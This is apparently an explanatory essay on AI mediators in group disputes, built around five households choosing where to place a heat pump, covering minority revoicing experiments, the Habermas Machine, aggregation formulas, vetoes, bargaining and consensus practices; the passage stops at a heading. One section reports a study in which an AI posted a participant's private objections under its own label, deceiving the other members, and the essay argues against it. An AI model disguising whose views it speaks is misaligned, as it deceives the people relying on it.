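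Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. Each group had an AI in only one of these discussions. For half the groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments. For the other half, it also passed on the junior's private messages.

The AI that wrote its own counterarguments worked in three steps:

1. After every eight messages, one part of the program summarised the opinion that most of the group seemed to hold.
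2. Another part drafted a reply that acknowledged this opinion and then gently questioned it.
3. A final check compared the draft with the AI's earlier messages, so that it didn't repeat itself.

Juniors rated their satisfaction with the decision 1.17 points higher on a seven-point scale when they had this AI than when they had none. They also felt less marginalised. One junior was relieved not to be "the only one who stood out from the group", which fits Nemeth's point about having an ally.

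This doesn't necessarily contradict Nemeth's experiments, even though a program told to argue is also a devil's advocate. Her team measured whether the majority thought harder, while Lee and colleagues mostly measured how people felt about the discussion. The AI could well have made the juniors more comfortable without changing the seniors' minds. The decisions are consistent with this, because they followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, with or without an AI.

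A dissenter may come away happier with a process that has done nothing for them. Lee and colleagues suggest asking everyone for a short reply to the AI's point before the group closes the decision, so that nobody can scroll past it. In the building, the mediator might ask, "If the machine turns out to be louder than expected, what will you do about it?" and wait for all five households to answer. Asking a question is also safer than arguing, because if the mediator argued against the cheap site, the other four households could reasonably complain that it had taken the fifth's side.

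### Revoicing a private message

In revoicing, the mediator takes one participant's private message and restates it to the group in its own words. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, made the original case for having an AI do this and present the view as its own. They expected people who feared the majority to speak more freely, and the others to judge an idea on its merits if they didn't know a low-ranking person had suggested it.

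In the 2026 experiment, revoicing worked like this:

1. The junior sent the AI a private message with an objection.
2. The program stored the message until the AI's next turn to speak, which came once every eight messages.
3. The AI paraphrased the objection and posted it under its own label.
4. If no private message was waiting, the AI posted a counterargument of its own, so that nobody could tell which of its messages came from the junior.

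Only the junior knew this was possible. The researchers hoped that mixing the two kinds of message would hide even the fact that someone in the group disagreed, which an anonymous suggestion box can't do.

It backfired. The table gives the estimated change in juniors' ratings, compared with a discussion without AI, on seven-point scales.

| Junior's rating | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments plus revoicing |
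|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 (no clear change) | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Influence on the group | +0.43 (no clear change) | −1.24 |

Revoicing was supposed to improve psychological safety, the feeling that you can disagree without suffering for it. Juniors wrote about 130 more characters in the group chat but didn't send more messages, and the increase in length was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

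In interviews, the seniors said they had paid little attention to the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. They presumably ignored the AI's own counterarguments for the same reason, but that didn't affect the junior personally. When the AI revoiced the junior's idea, the junior watched three people ignore it. One junior had expected the AI to get the idea more recognition and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Other juniors disliked waiting for the AI's turn, or thought it made them sound too formal.

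*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) concludes that a system can provide anonymity at the expense of authenticity, or the reverse. Hiding who wrote a message protects the writer, but it also takes away their credit for the idea and their chance to defend it. Speaking openly preserves both but removes the protection. The juniors seem to have been hurt because their views were presented to the group as a machine's. Secrecy itself may not be the problem, since *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups* (Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer, 2016) found that chances to talk secretly helped minorities gain influence.

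The experiment had one junior per group, so only 12 juniors tried revoicing and 12 others had the AI that wrote its own counterarguments. A drop of 1.40 points is large, but it could easily turn out smaller in a bigger study. The juniors were also acting out a role. They disagreed because their instructions encouraged them to, in an anonymous chat with strangers, and everyone eventually received the same pay. Someone defending their own bedroom might care less about credit for an idea and more about getting it across. Someone who must live beside the others for the next ten years might value anonymity far more than these juniors did. The researchers think revoicing could still be worthwhile where open dissent would bring severe punishment.

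### May an AI present a participant's view as its own?

The seniors in this experiment saw messages labelled as the AI's, some of which were really the junior's. That may be acceptable in a study, but it would be hard to justify in a mediation. A program that five households have agreed to trust needs to meet the same standard of honesty that the American Bar Association sets for lawyer-mediators.

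If the mediator posts the second household's private objection as its own, the other households will still believe that the split is four to one. They may dismiss an objection from a machine that they would have taken seriously from a neighbour, and some may decide that the mediator is against the cheap site. The fifth household never learns that it has an ally, and knowing this would probably encourage it more than anything the mediator could write. Hiding the source also does nothing for the fifth household's own objection, which everyone already knows about.

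The argument for disguising who raised an objection is that people like the second household would otherwise say nothing, and the group would never hear it. This is a serious argument when someone could lose their job or home, but it only works if the rest of the group doesn't know about the feature. Once the households learn that the mediator sometimes speaks for one of them, they will try to work out which one, which is easy with only five households. They may also stop believing that any of its questions are neutral.

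A mediator can protect people without deceiving anyone. It could announce at the start that it may pass on points from households that don't want to be named, and then introduce each point by saying, "One of you has asked me to raise this." These words reveal that somebody disagrees, so the mediator should use them only with that household's permission. As Lee and colleagues recommend, the household should also be able to see the wording, change it and choose when the message goes out.

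If even that is too risky, the mediator could ask all five households for at least one concern about each proposal and publish the full list without names. Everyone would know how the list was made, and the second household's objection would be one of several. Some concerns would be half-hearted, because households would have to submit one even if they had none. The mediator could then ask everyone to rate privately how much each concern matters to them, and publish the totals. If two households rated noise under the window as a serious problem, the fifth would learn that it wasn't alone, although the other three might work out who had joined it.

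The mediator may still ask questions it thought of independently. A model that has read the second household's complaint can't honestly claim to have thought of the same point itself, so the operator can have a separate model write the questions, using only the public discussion and the documents everyone has seen. If that model asks about noise, it reveals nothing said in confidence, and the second household can support the question.

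## Deciding how far the agreement should bend to one participant

After hearing the fifth household out, the mediator still has to decide how much to change the agreement to accommodate it. Insulation would cost everyone some money, and the roof would cost everyone more. A human mediator often works towards a compromise intuitively. A program that drafts agreements has to choose between drafts by some rule, and that rule largely determines how much one unhappy household counts.

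### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

An aggregation rule turns individual scores or rankings into one group choice. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements, uses one at several points. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members, who never talked to each other. Each member dealt privately with the program, and one question took about 15 minutes:

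1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. An approval model, which predicts how much a given person would agree with a given text, scores every candidate for every member. The program turns each member's scores into a ranking.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes, and keeps the winner.
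5. The members see several statements produced in this way and rank them themselves. The Schulze method again determines the winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The program writes new candidates in the light of the critiques, and the members rank the revised statements.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), each simulated election has 16 candidates, and the members then choose among four winners.

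The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time and counts how many people rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares the chains of victories that connect each pair of candidates. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and the candidate with the stronger chain ranks higher. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful when a model has written 16 similar ones.

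The members choose only among statements that have already won a simulated election, so a wrong prediction can remove an option before anyone sees it. If the fifth household writes about noise, the approval model may predict that insulation would satisfy it, and the households may never see a statement proposing the roof. This is more likely when the household writes only a short paragraph. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, used a small language model to estimate how 42 people would rate statements about abortion. The estimates improved as the model read more of each person's opinion, but they still correlated fairly weakly with the real ratings when the model had read everything.

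In a later assessment of the Habermas Machine, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest showing people the predictions made about them so that they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask someone what they would prefer when a prediction is uncertain. The five households have only three proposals to consider, so the mediator can simply ask everyone to rank them instead of using predictions.

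An option can also go missing because the model never wrote it down. If none of the drafts mentions the roof, no voting method can choose it. The 2024 system ruled out exact duplicates but had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse. *Habermolt* (2026), a similar system in which an AI agent represents each participant, lets an agent add its own statement when it judges that an important position is missing. A mediator in the building could let the households add missing positions themselves.

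### How much weight the minority got

The Habermas Machine did fairly well against human mediators. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen participant acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they had no round of critiques.

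Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the machine's statements leaned towards the minority. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions carried in the statement. The average minority made up 29% of its group, and its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers' explanation is that the first draft appealed to the majority, the minority criticised it, and the revision moved towards the critics.

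A weight of 0.36 describes the wording of a statement, not what the minority gets. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the system, gives an example in which three people were asked whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. Another thought the limits were mainly fine, and the third would have lowered only some of them. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate, then asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. It included the first person's reasons but not the lower limits they wanted. A statement for the building could likewise express support for quiet mornings and still recommend putting the machine under the window.

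The 2024 result also averages over many groups. In a group of five, a minority is either one person (20%) or two (40%), so an average of 29% mixes lone dissenters with dissenters who had an ally. The majority also grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of participants, compared with 20 to 26%. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, so many of those who moved were probably persuaded. Still, part of the agreement came from dissenters changing their minds, as well as from statements that accommodated their views.

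In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues repeat the minority findings without adding new measurements, and they are more cautious about what the findings imply for real decisions. They note that the system assumes people report their views sincerely, and leave open whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes were real. They call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" because a designer could change it to amplify minority voices. For high-stakes negotiations, they suggest using AI for only part of the work and leaving the details to existing practice.

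### From the average to the worst-off person

The 2022 system combined predicted scores directly, without turning them into rankings. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas that economists call social welfare functions. If *n* people give a proposal the scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, its value to the group is

W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

The number α measures inequality aversion, meaning how much extra weight the formula gives to people with low scores. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead defined as the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group, and only the least satisfied person matters. Bakker and colleagues call this last version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging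 arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

Suppose the households score the three proposals from 1 to 7:

| | A: under the window | B: with insulation | C: on the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four households | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| The fifth household | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean (α = 0) | **5.0** | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.19 | **4.51** | 4.00 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 1 | 3 | **4** |

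The opinions are the same in the last three rows, but each row has a different winner. A wins when α is below about 0.64, B wins from there up to about 5.3, and C wins above that. Whoever sets α therefore more or less decides where the heat pump goes. Leaving α at zero, which gives the mean, is also a decision about how much one person's misery should count.

Moving from A to B takes one point from each of the four households and gives the fifth two points. Moving on to C takes another four points in total and gives the fifth only one. Both moves lower the mean and raise the lowest score, but only the first raises the geometric mean. The households are deciding how much inconvenience four of them should accept to spare the fifth a larger harm, and they can discuss it in those terms without hearing about α.

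All of this assumes that a 4 from one household means the same as a 4 from another, an assumption Bakker and colleagues made for simplicity. But some people give a 7 to anything they like, while others rarely give one. The formula treats a moderate rating the same way whether the person has a mild preference or just avoids high ratings.

### Exaggerated scores and lone dissenters

People who know how the formula works can misreport their scores to change the result. If the mediator uses the geometric mean, B wins when everyone reports honestly. But the fifth household prefers the roof, option C, so it reports B as a 2 and C as a 7. The means become 4.19 for A, 4.16 for B and 4.47 for C, so C wins. Misreporting can also backfire. If the household had lowered B to 2 and left C at 4, A would have won, which is the result it wants least.

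The other four households can exaggerate too. If each of them raises A from 6 to 7, A's value rises to 4.74 and beats even the exaggerated score for the roof. The honest household then loses out. The mean is also open to exaggeration, since the fifth household could get B by scoring it 6. Going by the lowest score makes exaggeration easier still, because any one of the four could block the roof by scoring it 1, and B would win. If the scale started at 0, a single zero would also reduce a proposal's geometric mean to zero, so every household would have a veto whether or not the designer intended one.

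Rankings remove most of this temptation, because they record only the order of someone's preferences. The four households rank the proposals A, B, C, and the fifth ranks them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by four votes to one, so it wins under the Schulze method. The fifth household can't change the result by ranking the proposals differently. Unfortunately, the result would also be the same if the noise were going to make someone in that household seriously ill.

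If a rule protects dissenters according to how strongly they feel, they have a reason to exaggerate. A majority count of rankings limits exaggeration but leaves a lone dissenter unprotected. Tessler and colleagues are wary of scores because they are hard to compare between people and may be overstated. But voters can sometimes gain by ranking options dishonestly too. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is true of any ranking method that chooses one winner from three or more options, unless one voter dictates the result.

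A mediator that does use scores shouldn't treat them as measurements of harm. It could ask all five households to explain any very high or very low scores, and check their reasons as it would any other claim about noise or savings. It could also calculate the result under several rules. If the same proposal wins under all of them, the choice of rule doesn't matter. If the results differ, as they do here, the mediator should show the households the table and let them argue about it, because applying one rule without telling them would decide the dispute for them.

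### When changing the formula made no difference

In the one experiment that compared the formulas on real people, the choice of formula made no reliable difference, although the table makes it look all-important. Bakker and colleagues had their system select statements by the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest predicted score. They expected each method to do best on its own measure, so that selecting by the lowest score would leave dissenters most satisfied. None of the methods showed the expected advantage. The one clear difference was the opposite of what they expected, with statements chosen by the mean doing better for the least satisfied member than those chosen by the lowest score.

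The researchers think this happened partly because the statements that raised average agreement also raised the agreement of the strongest dissenter, so the formulas mostly favored the same statements. Errors in the approval model could have further obscured any differences. Either way, the result depends on what the group is deciding. A paragraph about taxes can include a qualification that pleases one person without bothering the others, but a heat pump has to go either on the roof or somewhere else. The null result is therefore weak evidence about choices between fixed options.

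It does suggest that a mediator should look for a better proposal before anyone argues about the formula. One possibility is to use the cheap site but switch the machine off while a night worker sleeps. Suppose the other four scored this 6, the same as A, and the fifth scored it 5. It would then win under all three formulas. It would also win on rankings, because the four would be indifferent between it and A while the fifth would prefer it.

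Blair and Larson tried to improve drafts by building fairness into the writing process. Their program writes a statement piece by piece and, at each step, keeps the versions that look best for the least satisfied member. They compared it with other methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, measuring how unlikely a statement would be if the least satisfied member had written it, so a lower number is better. The new method averaged 2.87, against 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine that ran on the same language model. The gap is large, but a language model did all the scoring, using the same kind of score the program was built to improve, and nobody asked real dissenters whether they preferred the new statements.

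### Protecting a minority with rankings

A mediator can protect a minority without asking how strongly anyone feels. Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian", because it can override a minority to satisfy even a slim majority. They accept that the Habermas Machine gave minorities some weight on average, but they want a guarantee that holds in every group. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

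Under this rule, a set of people can block a proposal if they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a fraction *s* of the group, that share must exceed 1 − *s*, so smaller sets need a larger share. For example, one household in a group of five can block a proposal only if it prefers more than four-fifths of all the options to that proposal.

With three proposals, the fifth household can't block any of them. It ranks two of the three above A, its last choice, which is only 67%. With six proposals, it could rank five above A, or 83%, which would be enough to block A. The households could apply the rule by taking turns, each striking out the remaining proposal it likes least. Five households would strike out five proposals and adopt the sixth. If the other four all had the same ranking, with A at the top, the fifth would strike out A and the group would adopt the four's second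 choice.

The protection depends heavily on who writes the list. If a model drafted 16 statements, one of five households could block the three it liked least. If four of the statements proposed the site under the window in slightly different words, one of those would survive. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the options has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. The Schulze method has the opposite weakness, which they illustrate with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins even if only a slight majority prefers it.

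They tested several voting methods on simulated populations of 100 people, with a language model playing each person. For each winning statement, they calculated what fraction of voters would have to be ignored before no group could block it. On abortion, the figure was about 0.1% for a method based on vetoes, 1.1% for Schulze and 8.7% for counting first choices. Schulze did worse than the veto-based method, but it seldom chose anything that a sizeable minority could have blocked. Its weakness would be more serious in the building, where the same four people agree on everything and there are only three options.

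Vetoes can also go too far, because a household could block an option it finds acceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) address this by asking people to rank the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. A set of people can then block an option only if none of them has marked it as acceptable. If the fifth household had marked insulation as acceptable, it couldn't later help veto insulation in the hope of getting the roof. In another version, a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option.

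Dong and colleagues also consider a minimum level of approval, which they say could reasonably be 90% in some settings and 40% in others. In a building with five households, 90% means all five, because four out of five is 80%. Their methods produce a list of permissible options and leave the final choice to another procedure. That would suit a mediator, which could present those options and let the households choose. A household can still lie about what it finds acceptable, but it can no longer gain by inflating a number.

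### Bargaining and compensation

None of these rules takes account of what happens if the talks fail, although a household's willingness to accept insulation depends on what it would get otherwise. The mathematician John Nash built this into a theory of bargaining in 1950. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains, where a gain is the difference between someone's score for the agreement and their score for their alternative to agreement:

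(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Here *d* is the value of each person's alternative. The geometric mean ranks proposals the same way this formula would if everyone's alternative were worth zero.

Suppose all five households must consent, and each scores having no heat pump at 2. Proposal A drops out because the fifth household would rather have no heat pump than a noisy one. Under B, the four gain 3 points each and the fifth gains 1, so the product of the gains is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 81. Under C, everyone gains 2 and the product is 32, so B is the Nash solution among these proposals.

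Now suppose the fifth household has just bought a new boiler and scores having no heat pump at 3. B then gives it no gain, so the product for B falls to zero and C wins with 16. If a majority can decide, the alternative to agreement is A. Neither B nor C improves on A for the other four households, so the heat pump goes under the window.

Nash's formula has the advantage of not comparing one household's points with another's. If a household doubled all its scores, including the one for its alternative, every product would double and the order would stay the same. But the formula gives more to whoever can most easily walk away. That may predict well what tough negotiators would agree on, but it is a bad guide to fairness if the fifth household's alternative is bad because the household is poor. The formula also gives people a reason to exaggerate how well they could manage without a deal.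 A household that would honestly score its alternative at 2 can get the roof by claiming 3.

Payments between participants make more agreements possible. Suppose the roof would cost $10,000 more than the cheap site, or $2,000 per household. The households will build on the roof unless they agree on something else. The fifth household would accept the noise for $3,000 on top of its own $2,000 saving. If each of the other four pays it $1,000, it receives $4,000, and all five households end up $1,000 better off than with the roof. This is the Nash solution if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If the fifth household needed more than $8,000, the other four couldn't cover the payment from their savings, and the roof would be the better choice for the group as a whole.

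If a majority could impose the cheap site, the fifth household would have to pay the others to move the machine. They would want at least $8,000, but quiet is worth only $3,000 to the fifth household after it has paid its own share of the roof, so there would be no deal. The machine would end up under the window whether or not the household's consent was required, but the household would receive $4,000 if it was and nothing if it wasn't. A mediator that describes compensation as generosity may hide that the building's rule on consent determines who has to pay whom.

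Compensation suits a household that bears a real and limited cost, but one that objects on principle may take the offer as an insult, and one that is short of money may accept an unfairly low sum. A single payment may also go to a tenant who leaves after a year, leaving the next tenant with the noise and no compensation. The mediator should therefore ask whether a payment would be welcome before anyone names a sum. If so, it could privately ask the affected household for the lowest payment it would accept and the others for the most they would offer, then tell them only whether a deal is possible. Both sides would still have some reason to misstate their figures, so they might miss a possible deal.

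### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think that designing a system to maximise agreement reflects a misunderstanding of what discussion is for. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Palomo Hernández's account, Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. He didn't think a good discussion has to end in agreement, and he has called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe.

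A mediator doesn't need to be faithful to Habermas, but two of Palomo Hernández's practical objections matter for a dissenter. First, the machine always returns a winning statement, so it can't conclude that people's positions are irreconcilable. Second, members write and rank alone, so they never have to justify themselves to each other, and any move they make towards the group is a response to a text designed to be acceptable. The fifth household could therefore end up with a well-worded compromise without any of its neighbours having explained why the savings matter more than its sleep.

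Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2024, when they replied that a group statement can reflect several views and that people may endorse such a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In 2026 they added that common ground can be stated as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that the machine's statements are proposals for people to revise or reject. They also see an advantage in keeping people apart, because members who write privately may be more candid.

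The reply answers the first objection better than the second. The voting method allows a statement of disagreement to win, and a statement can win without the group reaching agreement. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so most groups remained divided. But the designers trained and judged the system by how strongly people endorsed its statements, and a vague statement can get more endorsement than a frank account of a disagreement. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, warn that people may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, which makes their satisfaction an unreliable guide to the quality of a discussion.

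On the second objection, private writing helps a household that is afraid to speak, but it can't replace a reply from the neighbours. The mediator could use private drafts to find out what everyone wants, then bring the households together to respond to each other's reasons before they rank anything.

The mediator should also put "no agreement yet" on every ballot and ask each household to mark the proposals it prefers to that option. If insulation wins but the fifth household has placed it below "no agreement yet", the mediator has found the most popular proposal but not an agreement. An honest statement would then read: "All five of us want a heat pump. Four of us would accept the site under the window with insulation, and one of us would not."

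## Going on without a participant

Suppose the mediator has told everyone that four households accept the insulation and one does not. The households can keep talking, give up on the heat pump, or go on without the fifth household. Going on without it could mean anything from noting its objection to shutting it out of the discussion.

### Recording, standing aside, overruling and removing

People often run four acts together that need different kinds of consent and different reasons:

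| Act | What happens to the fifth household | Consent | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a dissent | Its objection appears beside the decision | It approves the wording and chooses whether to give its name | As many or as few as it likes |
| Standing aside | It lets the decision go ahead but doesn't support it or help carry it out | It must offer this itself | It can explain, but doesn't have to |
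| Deciding over its objection | The decision binds it although it said no | None from the household, but everyone must have known the decision rule beforehand | The other four explain why they didn't meet the objection |
| Removing it from the process | It can no longer take part in the discussion | None at the time, but it must have accepted the rules of conduct beforehand | Someone tells it which rule it broke and how it could return |

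Permission for one of these acts doesn't extend to the others. Four households may outvote the fifth on the site, but that doesn't give them the right to remove it from the group chat, where it could still help decide what hours the machine runs. If they remove it for insulting people, its objection to the noise may still be correct.

### Blocks and standing aside

Quakers have made decisions without voting for more than three centuries. At a business meeting, a clerk listens for what Quakers call the sense of the meeting, then drafts a minute for everyone to accept or correct. In *General counsel on church affairs*, Quakers in Britain acknowledge that some people may still disagree after the meeting accepts a minute. They ask those people to be reluctant to prevent a minute that the general body of the meeting feels is right.

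Friends Journal's *On "Standing in the Way"* explains that being a Quaker doesn't give someone a veto over decisions, though outsiders often assume it does. The community grants the privilege of standing in the way to members whose dissent it trusts, and it may decline to trust someone who shows no willingness to learn from others. If the members can't unite on a minute, the old policy stays in place and they drop or defer the subject, according to New York Yearly Meeting's *General Business Procedures*.

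This Quaker practice depends on a shared faith and on people knowing each other well, and five households that share a staircase may have neither. If an AI mediator weighed objections by how far the neighbours trusted the objector, an unpopular household's objections would count for less. Some Quaker advice does carry over, though. Clerks should remember that silence doesn't necessarily mean consent, and should give people who had disagreed time to say whether they now accept the minute. An AI mediator should likewise never record the fifth household as standing aside just because it didn't reply to a message.

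Activist groups and co-operatives have more explicit rules. Seeds for Change's *Consensus Decision Making*, a British guide for such groups, describes three ways to disagree. A member with reservations goes along with the proposal but wants the group to note their concerns. A member who stands aside lets the proposal happen without taking part. A member who blocks the proposal stops it, and some groups reserve blocking for objections so serious that the member would leave if the proposal went ahead.

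Standing aside works when a group is planning a protest, because a member who dislikes the plan can stay at home. The fifth household can refuse to help organise the installation, but it would still have to live with the noise. The mediator should therefore explain what standing aside would mean for the household, including whether it would still have to pay its share.

Because one block can stop everything, some groups restrict its use. Each restriction would affect the fifth household differently:

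- **Limiting the grounds.** Some groups allow a block only if a proposal would harm the group or contradict its aims. A member of a peace group could block funding from an arms manufacturer, but a personal objection to tobacco money wouldn't count. Under this rule the fifth household probably couldn't block proposal A, because its lost sleep harms only itself.
- **Requiring work on an alternative.** Others make the blocker attend extra meetings to find a solution. This deters casual blocks, but Seeds for Change warns that it is harder on people with health problems or caring responsibilities. A night worker might find evening meetings impossible too.
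- **Voting as a last resort.** If repeated attempts to resolve a block fail, some groups let a large majority decide, often more than 75% or 90%.

N Street Cohousing, a community in California, combines the last two. Members who block a proposal must organise a series of meetings with one or two of its supporters to write a new one. If they fail, the original proposal goes to a vote and needs 75% to pass. According to a 2012 article arguing against strict unanimity, the community had needed this process only twice in 25 years, with two meetings each time. That count leaves out anyone who kept quiet to avoid the meetings. Still, the rule is attractive for the building because four households out of five make 80%, so they could eventually overrule the fifth, but only after some of them had met with it to look for something better.

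Members also misjudge which option they need. Seeds for Change finds that some people block when they would be happy to stand aside, while others are deeply unhappy but too scared to block. Its guide advises asking for objections before asking who is in favour. An AI mediator could ask each household privately and explain what each answer would do.

### Scales with more than yes and no

A graded scale lets people show how strongly they support or oppose something. The City of Albuquerque's *Building Consensus* has one that runs from 0 to 5:

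- **0:** completely opposed
- **1:** serious reservations, but will not oppose
- **2:** some reservations, but can live with it
- **3:** mild support
- **4:** strong support
- **5:** full support

The second household praises proposal A in public but hates it in private. It might find choosing 1 easier than saying no.

An average would hide this information. If four households choose 5 and the fifth chooses 0, the average is 4, the same as if all five had expressed strong support. *Striving for Unanimity* (Kaner, 2014) distinguishes majority support with outliers from lukewarm support, and a mediator should do the same by showing how many households chose each number. It should also keep listening to a household that chooses 1, since someone who promises not to oppose a plan may only be tired of arguing.

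### Overwhelming agreement and the holdout problem

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, from a handbook by Susskind and colleagues, says a group should aim for unanimity but may accept overwhelming agreement as consensus if it has made every effort to meet everyone's interests and its members understood this definition from the start. Before deciding, the group should ask anyone who can't live with the proposal to suggest a change that would make it acceptable to them without making it less attractive to the others.

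The guide sets no exact threshold, but says a group could hardly claim consensus with less than 90% support. By this standard, a group can claim consensus over a lone objector only if it has at least ten members, since one objector in a group of nine brings support down to 89%. The four households may be able to outvote the fifth, but they shouldn't call the result a consensus.

The reason to stop short of unanimity is the holdout problem. Suppose nobody minds the noise, and the heat pump is worth $3,000 to each household. If all five must agree, the fifth household can demand $2,500 from each of its neighbours. Each neighbour would still come out $500 ahead, so they might pay $10,000 in total to a household the heat pump doesn't harm. But if a second household makes the same demand, the remaining three would each have to pay $5,000 for something worth $3,000, and the project would collapse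 even though everyone stood to gain from it. Each household also has a reason to delay, because the others need the last signature most.

If four votes are enough, the neighbours can ignore the holdout's demand, but they can also ignore a household that really would lose its sleep. A voting rule counts every refusal the same, whatever the reason for it, so it can't remove the holdout's leverage without also removing the night worker's protection.

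The guide's vocabulary can also blur the difference, because it applies "holdouts" to anyone who thinks they would do better outside the emerging agreement, including people with a good reason to refuse. Its final request for changes is useful for finding any remaining improvements that leave nobody worse off, such as changing the machine's hours. The roof would fail that test because it would cost the other four households more, even though it would solve the fifth household's problem. A household that asks for more than the test allows isn't necessarily being unreasonable.

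The guide does give the fifth household some protection against social pressure. Its advice is that nobody should have to give up their interests for the sake of harmony or the success of the process. A mediator following it couldn't tell the household to accept proposal A because the others were getting impatient.

### When a mediator should stop

In a mediation between two people, neither can outvote the other, so there is no settlement if one refuses. A mediator who can't run a fair process has to end the mediation.

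Standard XI of AFCC's 2025 family mediation standards requires the mediator to suspend or end the mediation if a party asks, if the mediator reasonably believes that a party can't or won't take part safely and effectively, or for other compelling reasons.

Some reasons to consider stopping a mediation concern danger, such as a threat to a participant's safety or a child's wellbeing, or a parent's threat to abduct a child. Others concern parties who can't take part properly, perhaps because of domestic abuse or substance use, or who misuse the process. A party might use the sessions to harass the other, delay matters or pry, or might withhold information the other needs to make an informed decision. The mediator should also consider stopping if they can't be impartial, or if the parties are about to sign an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is unsafe or unconscionable (grossly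 unfair).

One ground for ending talks is that a party "is using the mediation process to gain an advantage". Read literally, this would cover almost anyone who bargains. It makes more sense when applied to a party who has no intention of settling and attends only to learn the other side's plans. If an operator copied the phrase into a program's instructions without explaining it, the program might end talks whenever someone asked for money.

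Withheld information is awkward when the mediator learns about it in a private session. If the fifth household admits that it is about to move out, the mediator can't tell the other four, but they might be about to pay for years of disturbed sleep. The mediator can urge the household to disclose its plans and, if it refuses, end the talks. It shouldn't say why, although the sudden end may make the others suspicious.

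A mediator that stops because an agreement is unconscionable only withdraws its help, and the parties remain free to make the same agreement without it. Stopping looks paternalistic, since both parties may want to sign, but it interferes with them much less than rewriting the terms would.

Stopping can still favour one side. In a divorce, the parent who already has the house may be happy for the talks to fail. In a building that decides by majority, ending the talks leaves the fifth household facing a vote it will lose. AFCC asks a mediator who stops to take reasonable steps to limit the resulting harm and inconvenience, so a mediator in the building might first suggest that the other four households postpone any vote until the fifth has taken advice.

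If the fifth household walks out, the other four may want the program to carry on, a situation that doesn't arise in two-party mediation. The program could help them draft a plan, but it would no longer be mediating between them and the household that left. It should say so, and it shouldn't use anything the fifth household told it in confidence.

### Who restorative justice turns away

In restorative justice, people who caused harm must accept responsibility before they can join the joint meeting, which excludes some of them. Facilitators hold separate first meetings to check whether the person accepts responsibility and whether the case is suitable, according to *Overview of restorative justice processes*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. If the person denied everything, the victim would have to argue about whether the harm happened. The facilitator may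 also decide that a meeting would be unsafe.

ECOSOC's *Basic principles on the use of restorative justice programmes in criminal matters* (2002), the United Nations standard, allows either the victim or the offender to withdraw consent at any time. If the case goes back to the authorities without an agreement, the failure to agree must not by itself count against anyone in later proceedings.

The rule about failed talks would also be useful in the heat pump dispute. If the dispute goes to a vote or to court, the mediator shouldn't supply a report blaming the household that refused. Otherwise, the household would have to choose between accepting a bad deal and entering the next stage already blamed by the mediator.

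### Leaving someone out without a decision

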